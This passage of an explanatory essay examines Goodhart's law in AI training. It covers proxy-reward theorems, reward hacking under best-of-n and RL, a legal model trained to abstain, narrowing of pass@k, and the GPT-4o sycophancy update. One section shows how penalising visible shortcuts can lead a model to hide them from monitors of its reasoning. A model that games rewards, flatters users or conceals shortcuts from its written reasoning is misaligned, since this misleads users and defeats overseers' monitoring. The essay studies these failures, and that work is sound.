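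The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops and that nobody changes the proxy. Developers do stop training and revise their rewards, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the proxy can prevent the loss. Theorem 2 is best read as describing where unlimited optimisation leads, and it does not estimate how soon the harm begins.

### Can a proxy fail if it leaves nothing out?

These theorems cover only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. The philosopher Neth objected that a proxy might take account of everything people value, but in a simplified way. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues took up this objection and asked how closely a proxy can match people's values and still lead to the worst outcome.

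Their simplest model has a finite number of possible states, which people rate from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the AI's ratings differ from people's on at most a given share of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if optimising it strongly enough, by any method, brings expected true value down to the lowest possible. If people rate every state below 1, a single wrong rating is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist.

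Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting rated 0 makes two trains crash. A proxy that gives the first three settings the same scores but gives the crash 1.0 is correct for three of the four settings, yet a strong optimiser will choose the crash.

Perfect states make a catastrophic proxy harder to produce. Ratings can't go above 1, so a proxy can rank a crash above a perfect state only if it underrates the perfect state. If people consider 99 of 1,000 states perfect and use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic proxy must have at least 100 wrong ratings, or 10% of the total.

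The theorems prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Misrating a randomly chosen state would usually do less harm than rating a crash as the best outcome. But strong optimisation selects for whatever the proxy overrates, so even a rare mistake can decide the result. Cross and colleagues also find conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though it depends on every attribute people value. For example, adding zinc to a measure of harvests would not be enough if the measure gave it the wrong weight.

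### An omitted property can improve and still be neglected

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom to AI. An AI system's output has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system divides a limited budget of effort, such as computation, among the qualities, and each improves with effort but with diminishing returns. The system behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

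- covered by the evaluation: λr + (1 − λ)w
- not covered: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the developers value the quality, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that a quality the evaluation doesn't cover never receives more effort than it would under the ideal division of effort, and normally receives less.

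This result is weaker than an absolute fall. In the invented example below, developers value two qualities equally, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one of them, and w and r both equal 1. The system then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

| Budget | λ | Effort on measured quality | Effort on omitted quality | Omitted quality | Omitted quality under ideal division |
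|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 320 | 80 | 8.9 | 14.1 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 385 | 15 | 3.9 | 14.1 |

When the budget quadruples and λ stays the same, the omitted quality doubles. That is higher than the ideal division of the old budget could have made it, but the omitted quality still gets only a fifth of the effort. If λ also rises to 0.8, the omitted quality ends up lower than it began, despite the larger budget. The proof therefore does not imply that each new AI system will be worse than the last at whatever its evaluation leaves out. Comparing old and new systems can also miss neglect, because the right benchmark is what the new system could have achieved with a better division of effort.

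Wang and Huang propose a distortion index for each quality, which is the weight the system acts on divided by the weight the developers give it. Developers could estimate the index before releasing a system and look for problems in the qualities where it is lowest. The index is useful for comparing qualities, but one of the rules built on it is wrong. According to that rule, a covered quality gets too much effort only if its index is above 1, but effort actually depends on how the weights compare with one another. In the first row of the table, the measured quality has an index of exactly 1, yet it gets 80 units of effort instead of the ideal 50.

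Qualities that a measure leaves out do better when they depend on the same effort as the qualities it includes. If careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, rewarding a model for accuracy will also improve its coherence. Similarly, paying farmers for protein in wheat may protect some of its zinc.

Wang and Huang's most worrying claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* concerns AI systems that use tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that matter to the user, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools, from 45 pairs for ten tools to 190 for twenty. If developers' spending on evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, it will cover a shrinking share of what matters. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking will get worse without limit. That doesn't follow, because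 the unmeasured interactions might matter little or improve along with the measured ones. They also treat any single overall score as covering just one quality, but a score can reflect many, and optimising one that weights them as people would gives the ideal result.

### When the measure equals the goal plus an error

An imperfect measure can mislead even if nothing competes for resources. Suppose a developer scores many candidates, such as versions of a program, and keeps those with the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as

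M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. A candidate with a very high score probably has both a high G and a large error in its favour. How much each contributes depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Optimising an inaccurate measure does harm only if its errors differ between candidates. If every score is 5 points too high, the ranking doesn't change, so the developer chooses the same candidates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this case to show that an inaccurate measure can still be safe to optimise.

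If the goal and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than the average candidate, and the other 2 points are error. Higher scores still mean better candidates. Very large errors are much more common when the error follows a power law. If the goal can also never exceed 1, a score of 50 must be almost entirely error, so it provides almost no information about the candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several combinations of distributions, assuming the goal and the error are independent.

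| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Limited range | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Among top candidates, higher scores go with lower values of the goal |

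They also suggest a limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about half of them, and with 0.99 about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is too cautious as a general rule, because it comes from cases where the goal has a limited range and the errors have heavy tails. In one of their calculations, where the goal also followed a power law, selection became harmful only at around the best one in four million, although the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

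If the error is independent of the goal, selection can become useless, but it can't do worse on average than picking candidates at random, because a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given cut-off. Selection can do worse than random only if bad candidates tend to have larger errors in their favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the tail of the error gets heavier as the goal gets worse, and stricter selection lowers the expected goal without limit.

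*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies this kind of dependence between goal and error further. In one of its examples, candidates with a low goal tend to have large errors, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what the independent cases would lead one to expect. To judge whether a measure is safe to optimise, one therefore has to know which candidates have the large errors as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

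Suppose people value Y + Z but the score leaves out Z and measures only Y. The error is then −Z, which is tied to the goal, so the cases where error and goal are independent generally don't apply. Selecting for Y leaves the average of Z unchanged if Y and Z are independent, but lowers it if they are negatively correlated, as yield and protein were in the European wheat collection.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

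Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a measure can fail under pressure into four kinds, which can occur together.

Selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise, as in the example with normal errors. This regressional effect occurs to some degree with every inexact measure.

An extremal effect occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the measure relates to the goal differently than it did before. In the recommendation example, the proxy and true value rise together until the proxy reaches 10. Someone who had seen only proxy values up to 10 would reasonably expect both to keep rising.

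A causal effect occurs when acting on a system changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, a model may predict wind speed well at a site, but if a company builds many windmills there, the windmills slow the wind and the predictions no longer hold.

An adversarial effect involves other people with their own aims. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. The worker who cuts corners for piece rates is a milder example. More accurate measurement would reduce a regressional effect, but it would not have stopped people breeding cobras, because the authorities could already count the dead snakes accurately.

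### How true value changes as optimisation gets stronger

In the recommendation example, true value rises and then falls, but other curves are possible. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, mainly for best-of-n, a method in which a language model writes n answers to a request and the user receives the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing n adds optimisation pressure without changing the model.

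Suppose a model writes one or more answers to a question and the highest-scoring one is chosen. Suppose also that 1% of its answers exploit a flaw in the scoring, so they get the highest scores but are worthless. The true value of any other answer equals its rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to almost 1 for the highest. The expected true value of the chosen answer is then 0.49 if the model writes one answer, 0.81 if it writes ten and 0.36 if it writes a hundred. Ten answers usually include a good one and no exploit, but a hundred have a 63% chance of including an exploit, which would then be chosen.

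Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves:

- True reward improves throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It declines from the start.

They present a theorem that the curve can turn at most once under conditions that best-of-n meets, so only these four shapes are possible. They call this the "inevitability of reward hacking", but one of the four shapes is steady improvement, so the theorem doesn't make hacking inevitable.

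The theorem is also too general as stated, since it allows any true reward that is bounded and not negative. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score lies between the 30th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and nothing otherwise. If we pick the highest-scoring answer, its expected value is 0.60 with one answer to choose from, 0.72 with two, about 0.01 with fifty and almost 1 with 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Ruling this out requires a further condition, such as that true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar pattern in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, though they caution that these may be unreliable. A developer who sees quality begin to fall therefore can't assume that the first peak was the highest, though reaching a second one may take far more optimisation than is practical.

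Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often true reward falls as a proxy is optimised in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent moves across. For each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

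That percentage depends on the worlds and rewards the researchers chose, and it includes any drop, however small. The researchers also made the proxies by mixing true rewards with random ones, not by leaving out a particular property. The result shows that drops are fairly common even with random errors, but it does not estimate how often AI training does harm.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically. They represent each possible way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward as a direction. Optimisation moves the point in the direction of the proxy. While the point is inside the solid, both the proxy and the true reward rise if their directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. The faces work much like the constraint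 in the recommendation example, where the robot had to give something up only when it had no spare room left.

If developers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can calculate when to stop so that true reward never falls. Stopping at that point prevented every fall in the simulations, but it gave up an average of 10–44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world.

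## Do AI systems trained on a proxy lose qualities it does not measure?

AI systems trained on a proxy sometimes lose qualities it does not measure, and how much they lose depends on the reward, the choice of training problems and the length of training. A model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer almost stopped giving answers. Models rewarded for correct mathematics solved far more problems on the first try, but after long training they could solve fewer problems than before when given hundreds of tries. In other experiments, the unmeasured quality held steady or improved.

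The most useful experiments test the same model on the same questions before and after training, so a consistent difference in its answers must come from the training. To find out which part of the training caused the difference, researchers also need to compare two training runs that differ in only one respect.

### An early experiment with a model in place of human judges

To see whether quality falls while a reward model's score rises, researchers need an independent measure of quality at many points along the way. Collecting enough human judgements for this is very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

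This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these labelled pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which served as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and recorded the gold model's scores throughout.

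The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting version. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows these formulas closely:

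- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The gold score starts at zero. α describes how quickly it rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score would peak at about 150 answers and return to zero at about 24 million. The researchers derived the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold score well.

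Bigger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher, and more training data also helped. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The usual restraint, a penalty for drifting from the starting version, only had the effect of stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

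Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to an extremal effect, because random errors alone would normally slow the score's rise without reversing it. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the proxy gives longer answers higher scores even where extra words no longer help.

The experiment's main weakness is that its gold model only imitates human preferences, so it can't detect any mismatch between the gold scores and what people really want. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and may have shared some mistakes, which would hide part of the problem. The experiment showed that overall quality, as rated by a better judge, can fall while the proxy score rises. But because the gold score is a single number, the experiment could not identify a specific quality that the proxy omitted and that declined. The researchers had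 seen optimised models write very long answers where people preferred short ones, but in other experiments.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tracked each quality separately. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the text, not on whether the text contained an answer or whether that answer was right. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 even if it was correct, while the average output in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

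The table shows how the model did on 320 other questions from the same 16 tasks.

| Measure | In the reward? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per output | Yes | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per output | Yes | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Length (words) | Yes | 107 | 193 |
| Outputs that stated an answer | No | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | No | 50.0% | 7.2% |
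| Correct answers, when the model gave one | No | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Every component of the reward rose, but the share of questions the model answered correctly fell in all 16 tasks and reached zero in nine. This happened almost entirely because the model stopped stating its answer.

The instructions were to put the answer on the last line, and the researchers capped outputs at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than the cap allowed. The average output grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, so many outputs probably hit the cap before they reached the answer.

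Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and they offer a proof that never answering is an optimal response to the reward. But the proof assumes that a long text with an answer scores as well as a long text without one. On that assumption, the reward favored writing more but did not favor withholding the answer. They acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned not to answer or the cap cut its answers off. Testing the trained model with a higher cap would show which happened.

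It is also unclear whether the model's legal judgement changed. It was right more often when it did answer, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it gave five answers after training and got one right.

How bad the change looks depends on how one scores a missing answer. During training, the researchers also logged a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, the original model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, for an average of 0.10. The trained model was right 7.2% of the time and wrong 3.7% of the time, for an average of about 0.035. The score hardly moved because a model that guesses and a model that says nothing both score near zero. Someone who thinks a wrong legal answer is worse than none might also rate the two models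 about equally. But most users would surely want to know that the trained model no longer answers about nine in ten questions, which the average doesn't show.

Another measure, the Confidence Theater Score, failed in a different way. The researchers designed it to rate, from 0 to 1, how lawyerly an output looks regardless of whether it is right. It combined the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly all outputs were close to the maximum length and scored close to 1, so the score no longer distinguished between them. Sahoo and Shenk describe this as Goodhart's law applied to the diagnostic. That is a little harsh, since a score meant to flag lawyerly style should rise when the style becomes more lawyerly. However, its average rose only from 0.84 before training to 0.98 after, which would have been a weak warning of what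 had happened to the answers.

They also checked for invented citations by testing whether each citation had a plausible format. All 12 case names in the trained model's outputs on the smaller set passed. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests the model was repeating a memorised pattern. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, looks like a garbled version of the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Only a search of a legal database could tell real citations from false ones.

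The 43-point drop shows that a quality the reward does not measure can fall sharply while every quality it does measure improves, and that a diagnostic built from the same features as the reward may give little warning. The size of the drop cannot be used to predict the effect of ordinary training, because the results come from a single training run of a single model, and no developer would sensibly train a legal model on this reward alone.

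A proxy can also rise while the omitted quality stays the same. Wahi reports a case in which an optimiser rewrote an AI system's instructions without changing its parameters. One rewrite used the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

### More correct answers, fewer solvable problems

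Rewards from automatic checkers are harder to satisfy with style alone. Even so, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding correct answers in mathematics could reduce the range of problems a model was able to solve given many tries, which the reward did not measure.

They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

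1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Its average success on one attempt is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. Now suppose training raises its chance to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success on one attempt rises to 45%, but even with 256 attempts at each it can solve only the first.

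Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a separate, easier set of 500 problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
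| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Over the whole run, success on one Omni-MATH attempt nearly tripled, while success within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 percentage points, or about 43 problems. The tradeoff got worse with time. In the first 150 steps, success on one attempt rose 14.9 points and success within 256 attempts fell only 0.8 points. In the next 300 steps, success on one attempt rose 3.2 points and success within 256 attempts fell 4.4 points. On MATH500, the final drop was only four problems, too few to mean much.

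The same pattern appeared with other models and tasks, including programming and mathematics with diagrams. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before training than after. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one model solved 23 before training and 19 after, and all 19 were among the original 23.

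Lucky guesses are unlikely to be the main explanation for this pattern, although a model that tries many different answers will sometimes hit the right one by chance. Yue and colleagues checked by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming problems, where a program has to pass a series of tests, which is nearly impossible by guessing.

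They also tested whether the gap arose only because the trained models' outputs varied too little. Making a trained model's outputs as random as the original's slightly improved success on many attempts but did not close the gap. A small penalty for drifting from the original model, which might be expected to preserve its abilities, left success on one attempt about the same but greatly reduced success on 128 attempts.

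Whether the loss matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once benefits from the higher success rate and would not notice the problems the model can no longer solve. But a programmer with a good set of tests, or anyone else who can check answers automatically, could run the model hundreds of times and keep an answer that works, so the original model may be better for them on the hardest problems.

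Yue and colleagues say in their summary that the original models do better when allowed many attempts, but their detailed figures are more mixed. They compared six training algorithms on the same problems. Success within 256 attempts on the Omni-MATH test set fell with three of them, by up to 2.1 points, but rose very slightly with the other three. On MATH500 it rose with all six. There was therefore often no loss at this stage of training. The comparison was apparently made after 150 steps, because one algorithm's results are identical to those reported for 150 steps.

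They claim more broadly that this kind of training adds no new reasoning and only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it already had. One piece of evidence is that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that analysis covered only two problems. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original had not. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did better than the original at every number of attempts, so further training does not have to narrow what a model can do.

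### Does a checker's reward have to narrow a model?

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same decline but traced much of it to the choice of training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, giving it eight attempts at each problem on each pass through the set. Going from 5 passes to 20 raised average success on one attempt from 37.3% to only 37.7% on two difficult benchmarks, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

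Their explanation follows from the formula for pass@k. If the model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1, so more training on that problem can't improve this figure. But it can make the model more likely to repeat the solutions it already uses and less likely to produce others that it might need for different problems. Because the training rewards correct answers whenever they occur, it continues on problems the model has already solved. By the end of their standard run, the model solved 64% of the problems on at least seven attempts out of eight.

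The researchers also tracked individual problems. The model learned, mostly early in training, to solve some that it had failed on all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, success within 256 attempts rose above the original level on the difficult benchmarks.

They then designed a method that skips problems the model already solves on at least half of its attempts and gives the rest more weight the less often the model solves them. The table compares it with a similar training method that uses all the problems. Each cell shows the percentage of problems solved on one attempt, then within 256 attempts.

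| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on all problems | Trained mainly on rarely solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Training on rarely solved problems kept most of the gain in success on one attempt and did not reduce success within 256 attempts. The jump on AIME 2025 amounts to only three problems out of 30. The success rate on one attempt was slightly lower than with the standard method on three of the four benchmarks. The trade-off between the two qualities was small, and far smaller than the standard method's results suggest.

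The checker judged answers by the same rule in both runs, so a reward that ignores the range of problems a model can solve doesn't have to reduce that range. The result can depend on how developers apply the reward. Stopping early also helped. The comparison method solved 77.4% of OlympiadBench within 256 attempts after 5 passes, compared with 73.7% after 20. The experiments used one set of training problems and models of one size, so they don't show whether larger models would respond the same way.

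Chen and colleagues also caution that part of the apparent gain from a short training run may come from better presentation rather than better mathematics. The checker looks for the final answer inside a box, so a model can score better just by learning to put it there. When the researchers accepted a correct answer in any box, the original model's results improved on every benchmark.

Other work has found clearer cases of new ability. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned to navigate mazes. Before training, it almost always failed when the route had more than two steps or more than one turn, and it never solved mazes with at least five steps and two turns in up to 512 attempts. After training, it could manage routes of up to about six steps and succeeded roughly 10% of the time on mazes with two turns.

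Even 512 failures can't prove that the original model would never have solved a maze. If its chance of success were one in 5,000, it would still fail all 512 attempts about 90% of the time. But raising that chance to one in ten would be a large practical gain, whether or not the ability counts as new. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training can both shrink and expand what a model can solve, in two stages, as it moves probability from some possible answers to others. The results from Chen and colleagues also show both effects within a single run, in which the losses outweighed the gains.

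### When an unmeasured quality improves with the reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) concludes that rewarding correct final answers also promotes correct reasoning, even though the reward doesn't measure the reasoning. The paper introduces a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

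Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than a guess or a mistaken argument does, so rewarding right answers also rewards sound reasoning more often. In economic terms, right answers and sound reasoning are complements. The effect is strongest when guessing rarely succeeds. On a yes-or-no question, bad reasoning gets the right answer about half the time, so the reward favours sound reasoning much less.

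The ability to solve unfamiliar problems can also improve. Yue and colleagues trained their model only on Omni-MATH problems, so the reward did not measure performance on MATH500. Yet the share of MATH500 problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 34.5% to 76.3%. Better presentation may explain part of this gain, as Chen and colleagues found in their own experiments, but it probably does not explain all of it.

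Even in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score improved early in optimisation. Stopping at that point would have produced a better model by both the proxy and gold scores. Such cases matter because researchers who study reward hacking look for rewards that go wrong, so a collection of their findings can make losses seem more common than they are.

### How a penalty could hide shortcuts

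Developers also use rewards and penalties to discourage bad behaviour, but this training may remove the evidence they need to detect that behaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model has taken shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without doing the task.

In an invented example, a model uses a shortcut on 50 of 100 tasks, and the shortcut appears in its written reasoning on 40 of those 50. The developers then add a penalty for every shortcut that appears in the reasoning. After training, the model uses shortcuts on 45 tasks, and only 10 of them appear in the reasoning. Total shortcuts have fallen by 10%, while those that appear in the reasoning have fallen by 75%, so developers who counted only the visible ones would overestimate the improvement. The number that don't appear in the reasoning has risen from 10 to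 35.

The penalty could apply only to shortcuts that a person or program could see in the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid it by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training rewards both. Anyone who judged the result by reading that reasoning would therefore overestimate how much the model's behaviour had improved.

The proxy in this example does not measure openness, and losing openness also makes other losses harder to find. The example is invented, so it can't show how often this happens in real training, but it does show why seeing fewer shortcuts is weak evidence that behaviour has improved.

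### What finished systems can show

Most people use AI as a finished product, so evidence from products is closer to what they care about than a small experiment on mathematics problems. But this evidence is much harder to interpret, because developers usually change many things at once.

One example is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, group it with wordiness and excessive politeness as surface traits that tend to earn high scores without improving the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

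OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update. None of the tests it used to decide on the release was specifically for sycophancy.

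This fits the pattern well. Users' ratings measure whether people liked an answer, and the update made the model less willing to tell people something unwelcome, which the ratings don't measure. But the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its training data were. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. The case is good evidence that an update made an unmeasured quality worse, and weaker evidence that the new reward was responsible. To test that, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differed only in whether their training used the ratings.

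Comparisons between different companies' models are even weaker evidence. Suppose that models A and B come from different companies and get the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks, but A scores 15 points lower than B when experts hand-grade their work on real research tasks.

The index evidently leaves out something that matters for this kind of work, since two models with the same score should otherwise have done about equally well. But the comparison doesn't show that model A lost other abilities because its developers trained it too hard on what benchmarks measure. Showing a loss would require comparing model A with earlier models from the same company. Model A may well be better at research tasks than all of them and still be worse than model B.

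Models from different companies also differ in their training data, size and rewards, among other things. Model B's developers may have trained it on more work of this kind, which would produce the same gap without any loss in model A. The index compares models after training, and may not be the reward that either company used. Similarly, if two farms harvest the same weight of wheat but one farm's grain contains less zinc, we can't tell from this whether the zinc in either farm's grain has fallen.

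To find out whether training reduced model A's ability to do research, graders would have to score versions of the model from before and after a stage of training on the same tasks, without knowing which version produced which result.

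## How far does the crop case carry over to AI training?

The crop case is a good example of dilution, and AI answers can become diluted too. But it is poor evidence about what happens when a process optimizes for a measure, because nothing in a FACE plot does that. The same wheat would grow if researchers counted stems instead of weighing grain, whereas changing the reward in AI training produces a different model.

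### What makes the pattern checkable

It is easy to find two numbers that moved in opposite directions, and much harder to show that the gain in one came with the loss in the other. A study that can show this meets four conditions:

- It compares cases that differ only in the suspected cause.
- It measures the omitted property separately in each case.
- It tries more than one level of the cause, to see whether a larger dose brings a larger loss.
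- It has a mechanism that predicts something further, which other researchers can check.

One AI experiment comes close to meeting all four. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for long answers. They tried no penalty, a moderate one and one twice as strong, and trained the model four times at each level. With the strongest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without a penalty, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions was 41%, compared with 56%. The model's stated confidence was higher, at 84% compared with 80%, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was unchanged. Training without the penalty did not change factual accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the loss.

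The reason is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues think the training pressure moved from length to confidence, since leaving out hedges makes an answer both shorter and more confident. That could explain why the model sounded surer, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model was wrong more often. Perhaps shorter answers left it less room to work things out.

The table compares this experiment with the FACE trials and two sets of AI experiments from the previous section. These are Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments and the mathematics training that improved models' results when they had one attempt at each problem but worsened them when they had many.

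| Condition | FACE trials | Length penalty | Gao's reward models | Mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omitted property measured separately | Yes, zinc and others | Yes, factual accuracy | No, only overall quality | Yes, success within many attempts |
| Several levels of the cause | Usually two per trial | Three | Many | Several lengths of training |
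| Mechanism that predicts more | Partly: legumes kept their protein | Proposed but not tested | A formula predicted later results, without a mechanism | Yes: training on unsolved problems avoided the loss |

The FACE trials provide their weakest evidence on dose, or how the effect changes with the CO2 level, because most of that evidence comes from comparing separate trials. In the data that ter Haar and colleagues pooled, even the untreated crops grew at CO2 levels from 310 to 455 ppm. AI researchers can test many doses on the same model within days. But the crop result holds for dozens of varieties on three continents, while the length-penalty result comes from one small model trained against one reward model.

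### Three routes to a loss

A measured output can rise while an omitted property gets worse by dilution, by diversion or by exploitation.

In dilution, the whole grows faster than the part, as it does in the grain. In diversion, raising the measured output takes time, space or effort away from the omitted property. In exploitation, an error or gap in the measure lets it rise without a matching rise in what it stands for. For example, a farmer who sold wheat by weight could wet the grain. Strong optimisation makes exploitation likely because it favours whatever the proxy overrates. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, also describes this problem.

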